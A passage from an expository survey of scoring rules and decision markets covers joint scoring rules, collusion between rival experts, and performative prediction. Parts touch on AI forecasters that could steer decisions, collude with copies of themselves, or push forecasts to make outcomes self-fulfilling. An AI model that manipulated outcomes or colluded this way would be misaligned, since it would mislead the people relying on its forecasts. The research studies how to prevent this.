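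Capping the multiplier would bring back the incentive to lie, although statisticians often cap very large weights and accept a small bias. If the firm limited the multiplier to five, the campaign with the 0.1 chance would count for only half as much as it should in the expert's expected pay. Honesty would then earn −0.344, while an expert who reported a third for B and slightly less for A would earn about −0.333.

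### Contracts that pay more for unlikely actions

Most traders are used to buying and selling, and few would want to enter a table of probabilities. Chen and colleagues saw this as an obstacle in 2011, because turning their scores into contracts seemed to require variable payouts or large upfront costs. Wang and Pfeiffer accepted variable payouts. Their contract on an action and an outcome pays 1/d dollars if the principal takes that action and the outcome follows, where d is the action's final probability of being chosen. All other contracts pay nothing, and traders get no refund if the principal rejects the action.

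If the firm runs campaign B with probability d, and a contract on B's failure pays $1/d if B runs and fails, a trader who believes that B will fail with probability 0.75 expects the contract to pay d × 0.75 × (1/d) = $0.75. An ordinary $1 contract would be worth the same to her if the firm were certain to run B, so she has the same reason to trade until the price matches her belief. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that 1/d is the only payout per contract set before trading that always gives the same expected profit as the weighted scoring rule.

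The actual profits can differ a great deal. Take the trader who moves B from 0.5 to 0.25 in the logarithmic market, when B has a 0.1 chance. She can accept the weighted score, or buy 109.86 contracts on B's failure for $69.31, or sell 109.86 contracts on B's success for $40.55. Her profit is then:

| Event | Chance | Weighted score | Buying failure contracts | Selling success contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
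| Firm runs A | 0.9 | $0 | −$69.31 | $40.55 |
| Firm runs B, which fails | 0.075 | $405.47 | $1,029.30 | $40.55 |
| Firm runs B, which succeeds | 0.025 | −$693.15 | −$69.31 | −$1,058.07 |
| Average | | $13.08 | $13.08 | $13.08 |

The trader gains whatever the firm loses, so the columns also show who bears the risk. A trader who only buys cannot lose more than she paid, so the firm has no debts to collect. In exchange, the firm may owe $1,029.30 instead of $405.47.

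The firm may owe far more than that. A trader can buy a contract on B's success together with one on its failure. The pair costs $1 and pays $10 if the firm runs B, so it amounts to a fair lottery ticket on the firm's random choice. Because buying pairs doesn't move the price, she can buy ten thousand of them for a 10% chance of $100,000. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that no finite reserve set aside beforehand is sure to cover the firm's debts. This is true even if every option has a minimum chance of being chosen, so it is a separate problem from the one that approx-max solves.

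Wang and Pfeiffer offer two remedies. The first is to let traders only sell, as in the last column. The firm then pays for the contracts when it buys them and owes nothing further, but it must make sure that a trader can pay the $1,058.07. The second is for outside insurers to sell enough pairs to take over the risk from both sides. Wang and Pfeiffer concede that real insurers would probably charge for this, but suggest that a small fee might be worth paying because it would let the principal draw bad actions less often.

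### Whether anyone believes the promise

Traders will be honest only if they expect the principal to follow the draw. But once she has the forecasts, she would do better to ignore the draw and take the best action. In the hiring example, the manager has to be willing to hire the slower developer one time in ten. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior".

An expert who knows that the firm won't honour the draw goes back to lying. Suppose the firm announces chances of 0.9 and 0.1, divides the scores accordingly, and then always runs the campaign with the higher forecast. An honest report earns her −0.25 / 0.9 = −0.28, while reporting 0.2 for A earns her −0.1875 / 0.9 = −0.21. If she is only unsure whether the firm will honour the draw, honesty is still her best policy in this example as long as she puts the chance that it will above about 64%.

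The principal could let an outsider make the random draw and commit to the result, but she would still sometimes have to take an action that she has just paid to learn is worse. If worse actions have a smaller chance of being drawn, she has to take them less often, but she also owes a larger payment when one is drawn, which gives her a second reason to back out. Chen and colleagues thought that decision markets would probably need a more credible mechanism before anyone could deploy them.

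## Paying for advice and results instead of forecasts

A firm that will not run its worse campaign just because a lottery picked it can instead ask its expert which campaign to run, follow her advice, and give her a share of the profit. If a success is worth $1 million and her share is 1%, she expects $5,000 from recommending campaign A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and $2,500 from recommending B, which succeeds with probability 0.25. She recommends A, and the firm needs neither a random draw nor a multiplier. However, the firm learns only which campaign she thinks is better, because she receives the same share whatever she thinks of A's chances.

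### Recommendation rules

In 2014, Chen and colleagues worked out when a payment can secure both good advice and a forecast. In their model, the expert recommends an action and reports a forecast p of its outcomes. The principal takes the action, observes the outcome and pays the expert by a scoring rule S. Chen and colleagues call S a *recommendation rule* if the expert can maximise expected pay only by recommending an action that the principal would choose with the expert's knowledge.

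Under a proper scoring rule, an honest expert with forecast p has an expected payment of G(p), so she recommends the action whose forecast has the highest G. The principal therefore needs a convex G that ranks forecasts as she does, and she pays the expert using the scoring rule that G generates. The profit share is the case where G is a straight line, and Othman and Sandholm's payment is the case G(p) = p². Chen and colleagues prove that, leaving aside a technical condition, a recommendation rule exists exactly when some convex function represents the principal's preferences. The expert doesn't need to know those preferences, because she only has to maximize her own expected payment.

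Anyone who maximises an expected value has such preferences, but a parent with one cinema ticket and two children may not, if she would rather toss a coin than give the ticket to either child. A convex function is never higher between two points than at both of them, so no payment can make an adviser strictly prefer recommending the coin toss.

If G is strictly convex, the expert also has a strict incentive to forecast the recommended action's outcomes honestly. Chen and colleagues left open whether this is possible for preferences that no strictly convex function represents. The most important example is a principal who maximises expected utility over three or more possible outcomes, like the broadcaster choosing a show.

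### What else the expert will reveal

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer settled the case where an expert recommends an action and the principal always follows the recommendation. The expert's payment, which they call a *decision scoring rule*, depends on the expert's forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if the expert maximises expected pay by honestly recommending the best action and forecasting its outcomes.

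The Brier score fails this test badly when there are many outcomes. In a version that pays 1 for a certain and correct forecast, an honest forecast of ten equally likely outcomes earns 0.1 on average. If the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to lead to one bad outcome, the expert recommends the bad action because an honest forecast of its outcome earns 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action and its expected utility, but not about anything else in the distribution of outcomes, such as the variance or the chance of a particular outcome.

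The broadcaster example, with small, medium and large audiences valued at 0, 1 and 3, can illustrate the two steps of the proof. The first step is that an honest expert must earn the same amount from any two shows with the same expected value.

For the second step, take the two forecasts with an expected value of 1.4: T = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which the expert believes, and L = (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), which she considers reporting. L is a mixture of 10% T and 90% of a third forecast, M = (0.53, 0, 0.47), whose expected value is again 1.4. An expert who believes L and reports it therefore expects

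0.1 × (what L earns when T is true) + 0.9 × (what L earns when M is true).

Because the rule is proper, neither amount can be more than an honest expert would earn in that situation. By the first step, honest experts earn the same amount under T, M and L. The average can reach that amount only if reporting L earns it in both cases, so an expert who believes T loses nothing by reporting L.

### Buying shares in the project

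The payment therefore depends only on the reported expected utility and the utility y that the principal actually obtains. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that it must be a straight-line function of y whose slope is never negative. They interpret the slope as a number of shares in the principal's project, each paying $1 per unit of utility. Every proper rule then amounts to selling the expert shares on a price schedule that doesn't depend on the action she recommends.

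Othman and Sandholm's payment, 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure, is an example. An expert who reports p receives 2p shares, each worth $1 if the campaign succeeds, and pays p² for them. The price per share starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching q/2 dollars after she has bought q shares. If she thinks campaign A has a 0.5 chance of success, she buys until the price reaches $0.50. She then holds one share, which cost her $0.25 and is worth $0.50 on average, so she expects to gain $0.25. If she recommended B, which she thinks has a 0.25 chance, she would stop at half a share. That would cost her $0.0625 and be worth $0.125 on average, so she would expect to gain $0.0625.

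The number of shares the expert buys shows what she thinks a share is worth, and owning them gives her a reason to recommend the best action. Her purchase doesn't show whether she expects a steady return or a gamble with the same average, since a risk-neutral buyer would pay the same for both. The principal cannot let her hold a negative number of shares, because she would then profit from recommending actions that fail.

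Their full theorem also covers a principal who will learn something privately before she acts. Suppose the firm will find out whether a rival is launching its own campaign. The expert gives a recommendation for each case, together with a forecast Q̂ of what the firm will learn and an expected utility μ̂ for each case. Each share now pays out in only one case. If she puts the chance of a rival launch at 0.4 and the expected utility after one at 0.25, a share that pays only after a rival launch is worth 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and this product is the number that she reports as μ̂. Writing Q and μ for her true beliefs, a rule is proper exactly when her expected payment has the form

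s(Q̂, μ̂, Q, μ) = f(Q̂, μ̂)·(Q, μ) − ∫ f⁻¹(q) dq + C.

Here f maps the expert's report to quantities of shares and of securities that each pay $1 if a given case arises. Its inverse f⁻¹ is the price schedule, the integral is the total price of the quantities bought, and C is a constant. The share quantities cannot be negative, and f must be cyclically monotone, which means increasing in the ordinary sense when the expert reports a single number. The principal can give the expert a strict incentive to forecast the rival's launch honestly, because no recommendation affects the launch.

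The firm always takes the action that the expert thinks best, but it learns only one number about one action, far less than it would learn by randomising.

### When the options are known to differ

Boeken and colleagues found a way to recover the full forecast for the chosen action. Suppose the principal's utility lies between 0 and 1, and she knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some gap Δ. She asks for a forecast for every action, takes the one that looks best, and pays

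U + Δ × S′,

where U is the utility she obtains and S′ is a strictly proper score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for the forecast of the chosen action. The first part rewards the expert for getting the best action chosen. The second can never be worth more than Δ, so it cannot make up for the loss from steering the principal to a worse action. Once she has no reason to steer, S′ gives her a strict incentive to be honest about the action taken.

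For the two campaigns, suppose S′ is 1 − (p − y)² and Δ is 0.2, which is less than the true difference of 0.25. An honest expert expects a payment of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If she instead reports 0.2 for A and steers the firm to B, she expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125.

In this example the firm would be safe without knowing the gap. Apart from a constant, the payment is a fifth of a Brier score with a bonus of 5 for success, and a bonus of 1 is enough when there are only two outcomes. The gap matters for the broadcaster. If her three values are rescaled to 0, 1/3 and 1, and she knows that any two shows differ by more than 0.1, she can add a tenth of a three-outcome Brier score. An expert who believes T and reports L then loses about 0.016 instead of nothing.

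This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which covers rules that must work for every belief the expert might hold. The first step of their proof relies on shows that are equally good or very nearly so, and a broadcaster who knows the gap has ruled out such ties and near-ties. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their result relies on a lack of "space" in ordinary scores. If experts cared first about one score and used a second only to break ties, the second could be a forecast score. The gap creates room for something similar in a single payment.

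A principal who overestimates the gap can choose the wrong action. Suppose one show has the distribution T, with a rescaled value of 0.47, and another is certain to draw a medium audience, worth 0.33. If the broadcaster believes the gap is 0.5, the expert expects 0.81 from an honest report and 0.83 from understating the first show's prospects, because the broadcaster would then choose the second show, which is easier to forecast. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal could assume a gap for a "high-risk, high-reward" action such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. But such an action can have nearly the same expected utility as a safe one, and a principal who needs an expert to tell her which is better may not know whether the gap is large.

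### Experts who care which decision is taken

All these payments are designed for an expert who has nothing else to gain. If she gets a 1% share of a $1 million success, campaign A is worth $2,500 more to her than B, so a $3,000 kickback from the agency behind B would change her advice.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters with a stake in the decision, in a simpler setting where the decision doesn't affect the event. In its example, a mayor must hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, and she consults a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner. Suppose she rents the hall if he reports at least a 0.4 chance of rain, and he gets $50 if she does. The mayor also pays him 40 × (1 − (p − y)²) dollars, where p is the chance he reports and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If he believes the chance is 0.3, reporting 0.4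 lowers his expected payment from the mayor by $0.40 but earns him the $50.

Boutilier's remedy is a *compensation rule*, which pays the expert an ordinary proper score minus whatever he gains from the decision. The mayor deducts $50 whenever she rents the hall, so the forecaster's total income is just the proper score, and he again does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every proper rule in this setting has this form. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold, as long as he can see afterwards which venue she chose.

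But he may refuse to take part. At even odds of rain he expects a score of $30 and a deduction of $50, so he would pay the mayor $20 on average. If he believes the chance of rain is 0.3, he expects $31.60 for forecasting honestly. But if he also thinks the mayor would rent the hall without his advice, he would do better to keep quiet and collect $50. Adding a flat $20 to the payment solves both problems. The cheapest rule that always gives him a reason to take part pays him $50 if the ceremony is in the park and nothing if it is in the hall. That rule removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to forecast carefully.

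The mayor has to know what each decision is worth to the expert under each outcome. Boutilier shows that if she knows each amount only to within δ dollars, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if she always deducts, say, the midpoint of the range. Suppose the kickback is between $40 and $60 and the mayor deducts $50. An expert who receives $60 still gains $10 if she rents the hall. If she raises the scale of the score from $40 to $1,000, he will lie only when his true forecast is within 0.1 of her threshold. These lies do her little harm, because near the threshold she is almost indifferent between the two venues.

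### Many advisers and small distortions

A principal often doesn't know what her advisers stand to gain. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes at Harvard, studies a city that asks several scientists for the probability of an extreme storm and uses their answers to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the scientists gain from each dollar spent, and others own property that would lose value. The city doesn't know what data they have, what they believe or who has which stake.

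They prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee the decision that the city would make if it knew the scientists' true beliefs, unless that decision ignores their beliefs altogether. For example, suppose the city spends $100 million times the average forecast of ten scientists, and pays each of them up to $100,000 by the Brier score. One of them also gains $2 for every $1,000 the city spends. If she raises her forecast by e above her true belief, she gains $20,000 × e from the extra spending, while her expected score payment falls by $100,000 × e². The gain is larger than the loss when e is small enough, and her best choice is e = 0.1, which raises spending by $1 million.

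The general formula for the distortion in this example is γℓ²/(2nβ), where γ is the sum of the advisers' stakes per dollar spent, β is the budget for paying n advisers, and ℓ is the rate at which spending rises with the average forecast. Wüthrich and colleagues show that no other scheme can do much better in the worst case. When the decision responds more sharply to some forecasts than to others, they concentrate the penalties for misreporting where it responds most, which nearly achieves the best possible result for a family of decision rules.

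More advisers reduce the distortion only if γ stays the same. If each new adviser brings a stake of the same size, γ grows in proportion to n and the benefit disappears. To know how far the decision may be off, the city needs an upper limit on the total stakes, but it doesn't need to know who holds them. For decisions that jump at a threshold, Wüthrich and colleagues find that the worst-case distortion is at least a sixteenth of the jump, however small the stakes. This looks harsher than Boutilier's result because they measure the change in the decision, while Boutilier measures the principal's loss, which is small near the threshold.

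The city can keep its scientists honest if their stake is a bribe from someone who wants to make a profit, because it can make the bribe cost more than it earns. Suppose the city would spend $40 million on honest forecasts, and a builder earns 5 cents of profit per dollar spent. If the builder promises one scientist $2 for every $1,000 the city spends, total spending rises to $41 million. The builder pays her $82,000 and earns only $50,000 from the extra spending. If the city had a quarter of the budget for paying its scientists, the same promise would raise spending by $4 million, and the builder would pay $88,000 to earn $200,000. The city must therefore know roughly how much a briber could gain. The protection also depends on the bribe being a share of all spending. A builder who could see the scientist's report would need to offer her only a little over $1,000 to raise it by 0.1.

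### Experts who can act after forecasting

An expert may also be able to change the outcome herself. An employee who forecasts whether a project will finish on time can work harder afterwards or sabotage the project. Under the Brier score, if she thinks the chance is 0.5, an honest forecast scores −0.25. If she instead forecasts that the project will certainly be late and then makes it late, she scores 0.

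In 2009, Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied such experts and, according to Chen and colleagues, defined "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which give experts an incentive to take only helpful actions. Othman and Sandholm's payment has this effect in the employee's case. An honest forecast of 0.5 earns her 0.25 on average, while forecasting failure and causing it earns 0. If she can raise the chance of success to 0.8, she expects 0.64, so she will do the extra work if it costs her less than 0.39.

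The employer doesn't need to know what the employee can do, because her expected pay rises with the project's chance of success however she changes it, but does need to know that she has no other interest in the result. Boutilier notes that Shi and his co-authors gave their experts no income apart from the payment for forecasting. If a rival company offered this employee more than 0.5 for a failed project, sabotage would again be her best plan.

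## Several forecasters: markets, rivals and peer scoring

A firm can stop a single expert from steering it to the worse campaign by adding 1 to her Brier score whenever the campaign succeeds. In a market this bonus cancels, because a trader is paid the difference between two scores and the bonus is part of both. Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision market always takes the action with the highest forecast, then under any scoring rule there are prices at which a trader gains by misreporting, even if she trades only once.

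### Traders look for mispriced actions

Suppose the market gives campaign A a 0.5 chance of success and campaign B a 0.1 chance. A trader knows that A's price is right but that B's true chance is 0.4. If she honestly raises B to 0.4, the firm runs A, and she earns nothing because she left A's forecast alone. If she raises B to 0.51, the firm runs B, and under the Brier score she expects

(0.1 − 0.4)² − (0.51 − 0.4)² = 0.09 − 0.0121 = 0.0779.

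A trader's expected profit is the squared error of the old forecast minus the squared error of hers, for whichever action the firm takes. The bonus gives a single expert a reason to favour the action most likely to succeed, but a trader favours the action that earlier traders priced least accurately. Other strictly proper rules have the same defect. If B's true chance of success is only just below A's price, a trader can overstate B slightly so that the firm chooses it. The overstatement barely reduces her profit, and she earns a definite amount for replacing B's inaccurate old price.

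A trader may also correct only part of an error. If the market prices B at 0.6 and its true chance is 0.25, a full correction makes the firm switch to A and earns her nothing. Lowering the price only to 0.51 keeps B ahead of A and earns her about 0.055.

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader's expected profit is fixed once she trades, because the outcome will be observed whatever later traders do. In a decision market, it also depends on later trades, which can change the campaign the firm runs. An honest trader who moved B's price from 0.1 to 0.4 expects 0.09 if a later trader lowers A's price below 0.4, and nothing otherwise. Randomising the decision and dividing the scores by the probability of the choice made removes this dependence, but the firm must sometimes run the worse campaign. Other proposals let it always run the campaign that looks best.

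### Joint scoring rules

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, replaces the sequence of traders with rival experts who report at the same time. Each expert gives a forecast for every action. After the principal has acted, each receives her own score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others. With two experts, the payment to the first is

s(her forecast) − s(her rival's forecast),

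where s is a strictly proper and symmetric rule such as the Brier score. The payments always add up to zero. An easily predicted action raises both experts' scores by the same amount, so neither gains by steering the principal towards it. The principal can add a flat fee without changing this.

She also needs a decision rule for experts who disagree. Under Hudson's main rule, she judges each action by the most favourable forecast that anyone gave it, and takes the action that comes out best. Hudson proves that if there are at least two experts and all of them know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium they forecast the best action honestly and the principal takes it. (In an equilibrium, no expert can gain by changing only her own report.)

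In the paper's hospital example, patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. A single expert paid by the Brier score would claim that more than 90% die with extra care, because the hospital would then withhold the care, and a 90% death rate is easier to forecast than a 20% one. If two experts both tell this lie, each earns zero. But if one switches to the true 20%, the hospital follows her more hopeful forecast and gives the care, and she beats her rival by about 0.5, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

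Exaggeration fails too. If both experts give campaign B a 0.6 chance when the truth is 0.25, either can drop to 0.25 without changing the firm's choice, because the firm still goes by the other's 0.6. The expert who drops then gains 0.35², or 0.1225, on average. If the firm went by the lowest forecast instead, it would lose the protection against understatement, because one honest expert could not get a good campaign chosen if her rival had understated its chances.

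Few firms would ignore half of the forecasts they paid for. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works if there are two experts and the firm maximises expected utility, or ranks forecasts in a similarly regular way. With three experts it can fail. Suppose A's true chance is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, and all three experts report 0 for A and 0.8 for B. The most one expert can do to favour A is to report 1 for A and 0 for B, which makes the averages 0.33 and 0.53. The firm still runs B, so no expert can gain by being the only one to report the truth about A.

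The manipulation that made the decision market fail now helps keep the experts honest about the action not taken. If A's chance is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, an expert who reports 0.1 for B lets her rival report 0.51 for B, get B chosen and gain 0.0779 in expectation. With two experts and the Brier score, neither forecast for B can be off by more than 0.1 in equilibrium, which is the gap between the two campaigns' chances. The principal can get exact forecasts for the runners-up by randomising, but only among actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth, so she never has to risk a disastrous one.

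Hudson also considers a rule under which the principal takes any action the experts disagree about. Complete honesty is then the only equilibrium, but the rule has little practical use because the slightest noise in the reports would make the principal take an arbitrary action.

Experts can also influence the outcome through details that the list of actions leaves open. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast that he won't enjoy his meal may lead him to order something cheap. The list should therefore include individual dishes, which may make it very long. Hudson shows that the diner can search it by repeated halving, asking each time what would happen if he continued the search in one half or the other. A thousand dishes take ten rounds. One comparison is enough if he first asks an expert which dish he will end up choosing, then compares that dish with all the others as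 a group.

These zero-sum payments are the only symmetric ones that can work for every principal with consistent preferences. Hudson concludes that such an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident in AI systems, so developers would have to build it in.

### When the rivals know different things

The theorem assumes that every expert knows the truth. In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a longer account of the same work, the incentive to steer returns when one expert is ignorant. Suppose she gives every campaign a 0.5 chance and the firm averages the two reports. Her informed rival knows that A's chance is 0.5 and B's is 0.25. If he reports honestly, the firm runs A and he wins nothing, because her guess about A is right. If he reports 0.2 for A, the same false report that benefited the single expert, the averages are 0.35 for A and 0.375 for B, so the firm runs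 B and he wins 0.0625.

When experts hold different pieces of information, each does best to report a higher chance for B than she currently believes. Her forecast for B counts only if the firm runs B, and the firm is more likely to run B when her rival thinks well of it, so a decision to run B is good news about B. Hudson spent much of the project seeking a rule that would overcome this and now doubts that one exists. Repeated public forecasts might lead the experts to pool what they know, but nobody has ruled out that an expert would mislead her rivals early on to profit from their mistakes later.

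Two copies of one AI model would share the same information, but each would have to treat the other's forecast as fixed. A copy that expects the other to repeat whatever it reports also expects a payment of zero for any report, so it has no reason to report truthfully. Ensuring that a model treats the other copy's forecast as fixed is an open problem.

Collusion is a weakness of any scheme in which honest experts expect to earn only a fee. Two experts who tell the same lie still earn the fee, so only the temptation to betray each other stops them. If they trusted each other, a small kickback from the agency behind campaign B could buy both reports, whereas bribing the adviser with the 1% share would take more than $2,500. Collusion can also be useful. Hudson notes that averaging works with any number of experts if the honest ones can join forces against a liar, which would solve the problem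 of the three experts who all reported 0 for A.

### Splitting the work between two experts

Oesterheld raised a simple objection to an early version of the proposal. If two experts have the same information, the principal can ask the first what to do and pay that expert in proportion to the result. The principal can then ask the second what will happen if the advice is followed, and pay that expert by an ordinary proper scoring rule. This gives the principal the best action and a full forecast of its outcomes. Neither expert's incentive depends on what the other knows, so both still have an incentive to be honest when their information differs.

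Hudson answers that the adviser's pay requires the principal to put a value on outcomes. This is a demanding requirement for AI systems, because a developer who could write down what people value could train a system to pursue it directly. If the principal instead reports her satisfaction afterwards, the adviser gains by influencing the report. Under joint scoring, the principal only has to say which forecast she prefers.

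Oesterheld replied that choosing between forecasts may be harder for the decision maker than paying an adviser. She can pay an adviser by valuing only the outcome that happened, but to choose between forecasts she has to weigh many possible outcomes, most of which will never happen. Experts could also look for actions whose forecasts merely look good to her. Where results are easy to value and hard to fake, splitting the work seems better because it doesn't rely on shared knowledge.

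Joint scoring has one clear advantage for principals who don't maximise an expected value. No payment could give an adviser a strict incentive to recommend a coin toss to the parent with one cinema ticket, but under joint scoring, rival experts would forecast the results of all three options and the parent could pick the toss.

### Forecasting a proxy

Neither arrangement combines information held by different people, which is the usual reason for opening a market. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer keep the market but have traders forecast evidence that the principal holds, such as the results of a customer survey about one of the campaigns. She keeps this evidence secret until trading ends. She can check the forecasts against it whichever campaign she runs, so the traders' pay doesn't depend on her decision and she is free to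 take the best action every time.

In the simulations, the evidence is a yes-or-no signal that is right two times out of three. A trader who thinks that a campaign will succeed with probability q should forecast a favourable signal with probability (1 + q)/3, which is 0.5 for A and about 0.42 for B. The principal can convert these prices back into success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, then update them with her own evidence. For example, a favourable signal about B would raise its chance of success from 0.25 to 0.4. If she has evidence about only one campaign, the traders must not know which, or they would have no reason to forecast the other carefully.

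Weak evidence also weakens the incentive. When a trader misstates B's chance, her forecast of the signal moves by only a third as much, so the Brier penalty falls to a ninth. She earns money for predicting the survey, so anything she knows about the campaign that a survey would miss doesn't affect her pay. The principal must also report her own evidence honestly, although she could save money by lying.

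A principal with no evidence can make one of the traders an adviser, offering him a share of the profit in exchange for his signal, and have the others forecast that signal. Or she can collect signals from two people and pay them when they agree, a method called *peer prediction*. These peers could profit by always giving the same answer, so Wang and Pfeiffer borrow a scheme that uses their answers to earlier, similar questions to penalise blind agreement. The adviser must not trade or collude with the traders, and the peers must not collude with each other or with the traders.

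### Auctioning the decision

Oesterheld has also described *decision auctions*. The firm auctions one share in each campaign, runs the campaign whose share sold for more, and refunds the buyer of the other share. It then pays the remaining shareholder in proportion to the campaign's results, for example $1 if the campaign succeeds.

The trader who knew that B's chance was 0.4 when A's price was 0.5 earned 0.0779 in the market by exaggerating B's prospects. In the auction, she would lose over $0.10 by doing so, because she would have to bid more than $0.50 for a share worth $0.40. She has to beat the highest rival bid whichever campaign she backs, so if she bids at all, she backs the one she believes most likely to succeed. A pessimist can't talk down a good campaign either, because he can only refuse to buy, and someone who knows better can outbid him.

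A decision market can keep rejecting a good option that traders have underpriced. The auction has the opposite bias, because the most optimistic bidder wins and may simply have overlooked a risk. But the firm then tries the option, so an optimist who was wrong loses money and has less to bid with next time. As with a profit share, the firm has to put a value on the result, and the auction fails if a bidder has other reasons to care about the decision.

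### When the price moves the event

In all these schemes the forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice of an action. A market price can also act on the event directly. Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of a newspaper forecast of a bank run, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

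A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after its announcement, so that f(p) = p. Here the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

Suppose the forecast is the price of a contract that pays $1 if there is a run, and that each trader is too small to move it. At a price of $0.30 the chance of a run is about 0.25, so traders sell until the price falls to $0.10. At $0.70 the chance is about 0.72, so they buy until the price rises to $0.90. They have no reason to stop anywhere else, and Oesterheld and colleagues find that such markets end at or close to a fixed point. The final price is accurate, but whether the bank survives may depend on where trading began.

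A trader rich enough to move the price by herself can also change the probability of the outcome, which gives her a reason to push the price away from an accurate forecast. Schitter and Abriola (2025) model such a market as a game and study how far the traders' best forecasts can be from the true probability.

Zero-sum scoring also leads to fixed points. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* describes a version in which one expert publishes a forecast, and the others see it and then submit sealed forecasts. The sealed forecasts cannot affect the event, so any expert who submits one can beat an inaccurate published forecast. If a fixed point exists, every expert forecasts the same one in equilibrium. Their pay gives them no reason to prefer one fixed point to another, such as the 10% chance of a bank run to the 90% chance.

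## Forecasts that change their own odds

Social scientists were arguing about such forecasts more than twenty years before Brier published his score. As Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. People react to a prediction, and their reaction can falsify it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the reaction makes the prediction come true.

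Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, replied to Morgenstern. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a correct public prediction can exist even though people react to it. The *reaction function* f gives the true probability f(p) after the expert has announced p. For a yes-or-no event, the proof can be shown on a graph of f over forecasts from 0 to 1, with a diagonal line where the true probability equals the announced one. The curve cannot start below the diagonal at 0 or end above it at 1, so if it has no jumps it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point is correct.

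The proof depends on the curve having no jumps. In the epidemic where the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, f drops from 1 to 0 at that point and never touches the diagonal. If the chance of distancing instead rose steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.4 to 1 at a forecast of 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question for a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

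### When conditioning restores a correct answer

The epidemic forecaster could make a correct forecast by making it conditional ("many cases without distancing, few with it"). Boeken and colleagues showed that if a forecaster knows only which variables influence which others, she can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists exactly when the variables she conditions on block every connection between the forecast and the outcome. Climate scientists use conditional forecasts when they predict global temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution.

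If people also stay at home after reading the news, the forecaster can add staying at home to the list of conditions. A hidden common cause is harder to deal with. Suppose the government imposes distancing either because the forecast is alarming or because its own unpublished hospital data are. If it imposes distancing after a mild forecast, the hospital data must be alarming, so the chance of many cases given distancing depends on what the forecaster announced. Forecasters can also avoid the problem by predicting events that happen too soon for the announcement to affect them. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 study in Germany and Poland whose forecasters kept to short horizons for this reason.

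The old dispute was about whether a correct forecast exists. A principal who pays an expert for forecasts also needs to know whether the expert will choose to announce the correct one.

### The best-paid forecast

Suppose a well-known analyst forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and backers prefer to join a campaign that looks likely to succeed. If she announces p, the true probability is

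f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The campaign has a 0.3 chance of success after a forecast of certain failure and a 0.8 chance after a forecast of certain success. The only correct forecast is 0.6, because a forecast of 0.6 gives the campaign a 0.6 chance of success.

With f(p) as the true probability, the analyst's expected Brier score simplifies to

−0.3 + 0.1p.

The expected score rises all the way to p = 1. An analyst who honestly announces 0.6 expects a score of −0.24, while one who announces certain success expects −0.20, even though the campaign then has a one-in-five chance of failing. Exaggerating lowers her expected score by 0.04 for inaccuracy but raises it by 0.08 because it makes the outcome more predictable.

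*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes two ideas of the best parameters for a machine-learning model whose use changes the data it meets. Oesterheld and colleagues adapted both ideas to probability forecasts. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest expected score once its own effect on the outcome is included, so it maximises S(p, f(p)). A forecast p* is *performatively stable* if no other report would have a higher expected score against the probability that p* brings about, so it maximises S(p, f(p*)) over p. In the example, 1 is optimal and 0.6 is stable. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f.

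### Why the optimum is almost never honest

The slope of the expected score shows both pressures on the analyst at once. If G(p) is again what an honest expert expects to earn, the slope at p is

G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + f′(p) × G′(p).

The first part rewards her for moving her report towards the truth. The second is her influence, f′(p), multiplied by the rate at which an honest expert's pay rises as the event becomes more likely. At a fixed point the first part is zero. In the example the second part is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so she gains by reporting a higher probability.

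The second part vanishes only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event, or if G happens to have its low point at the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is performatively optimal. The principal could move G's low point to the fixed point only if she already knew the forecast she is paying for. Certainty is an exception, because a forecast of 1 that makes the event certain is correct and earns the highest possible score.

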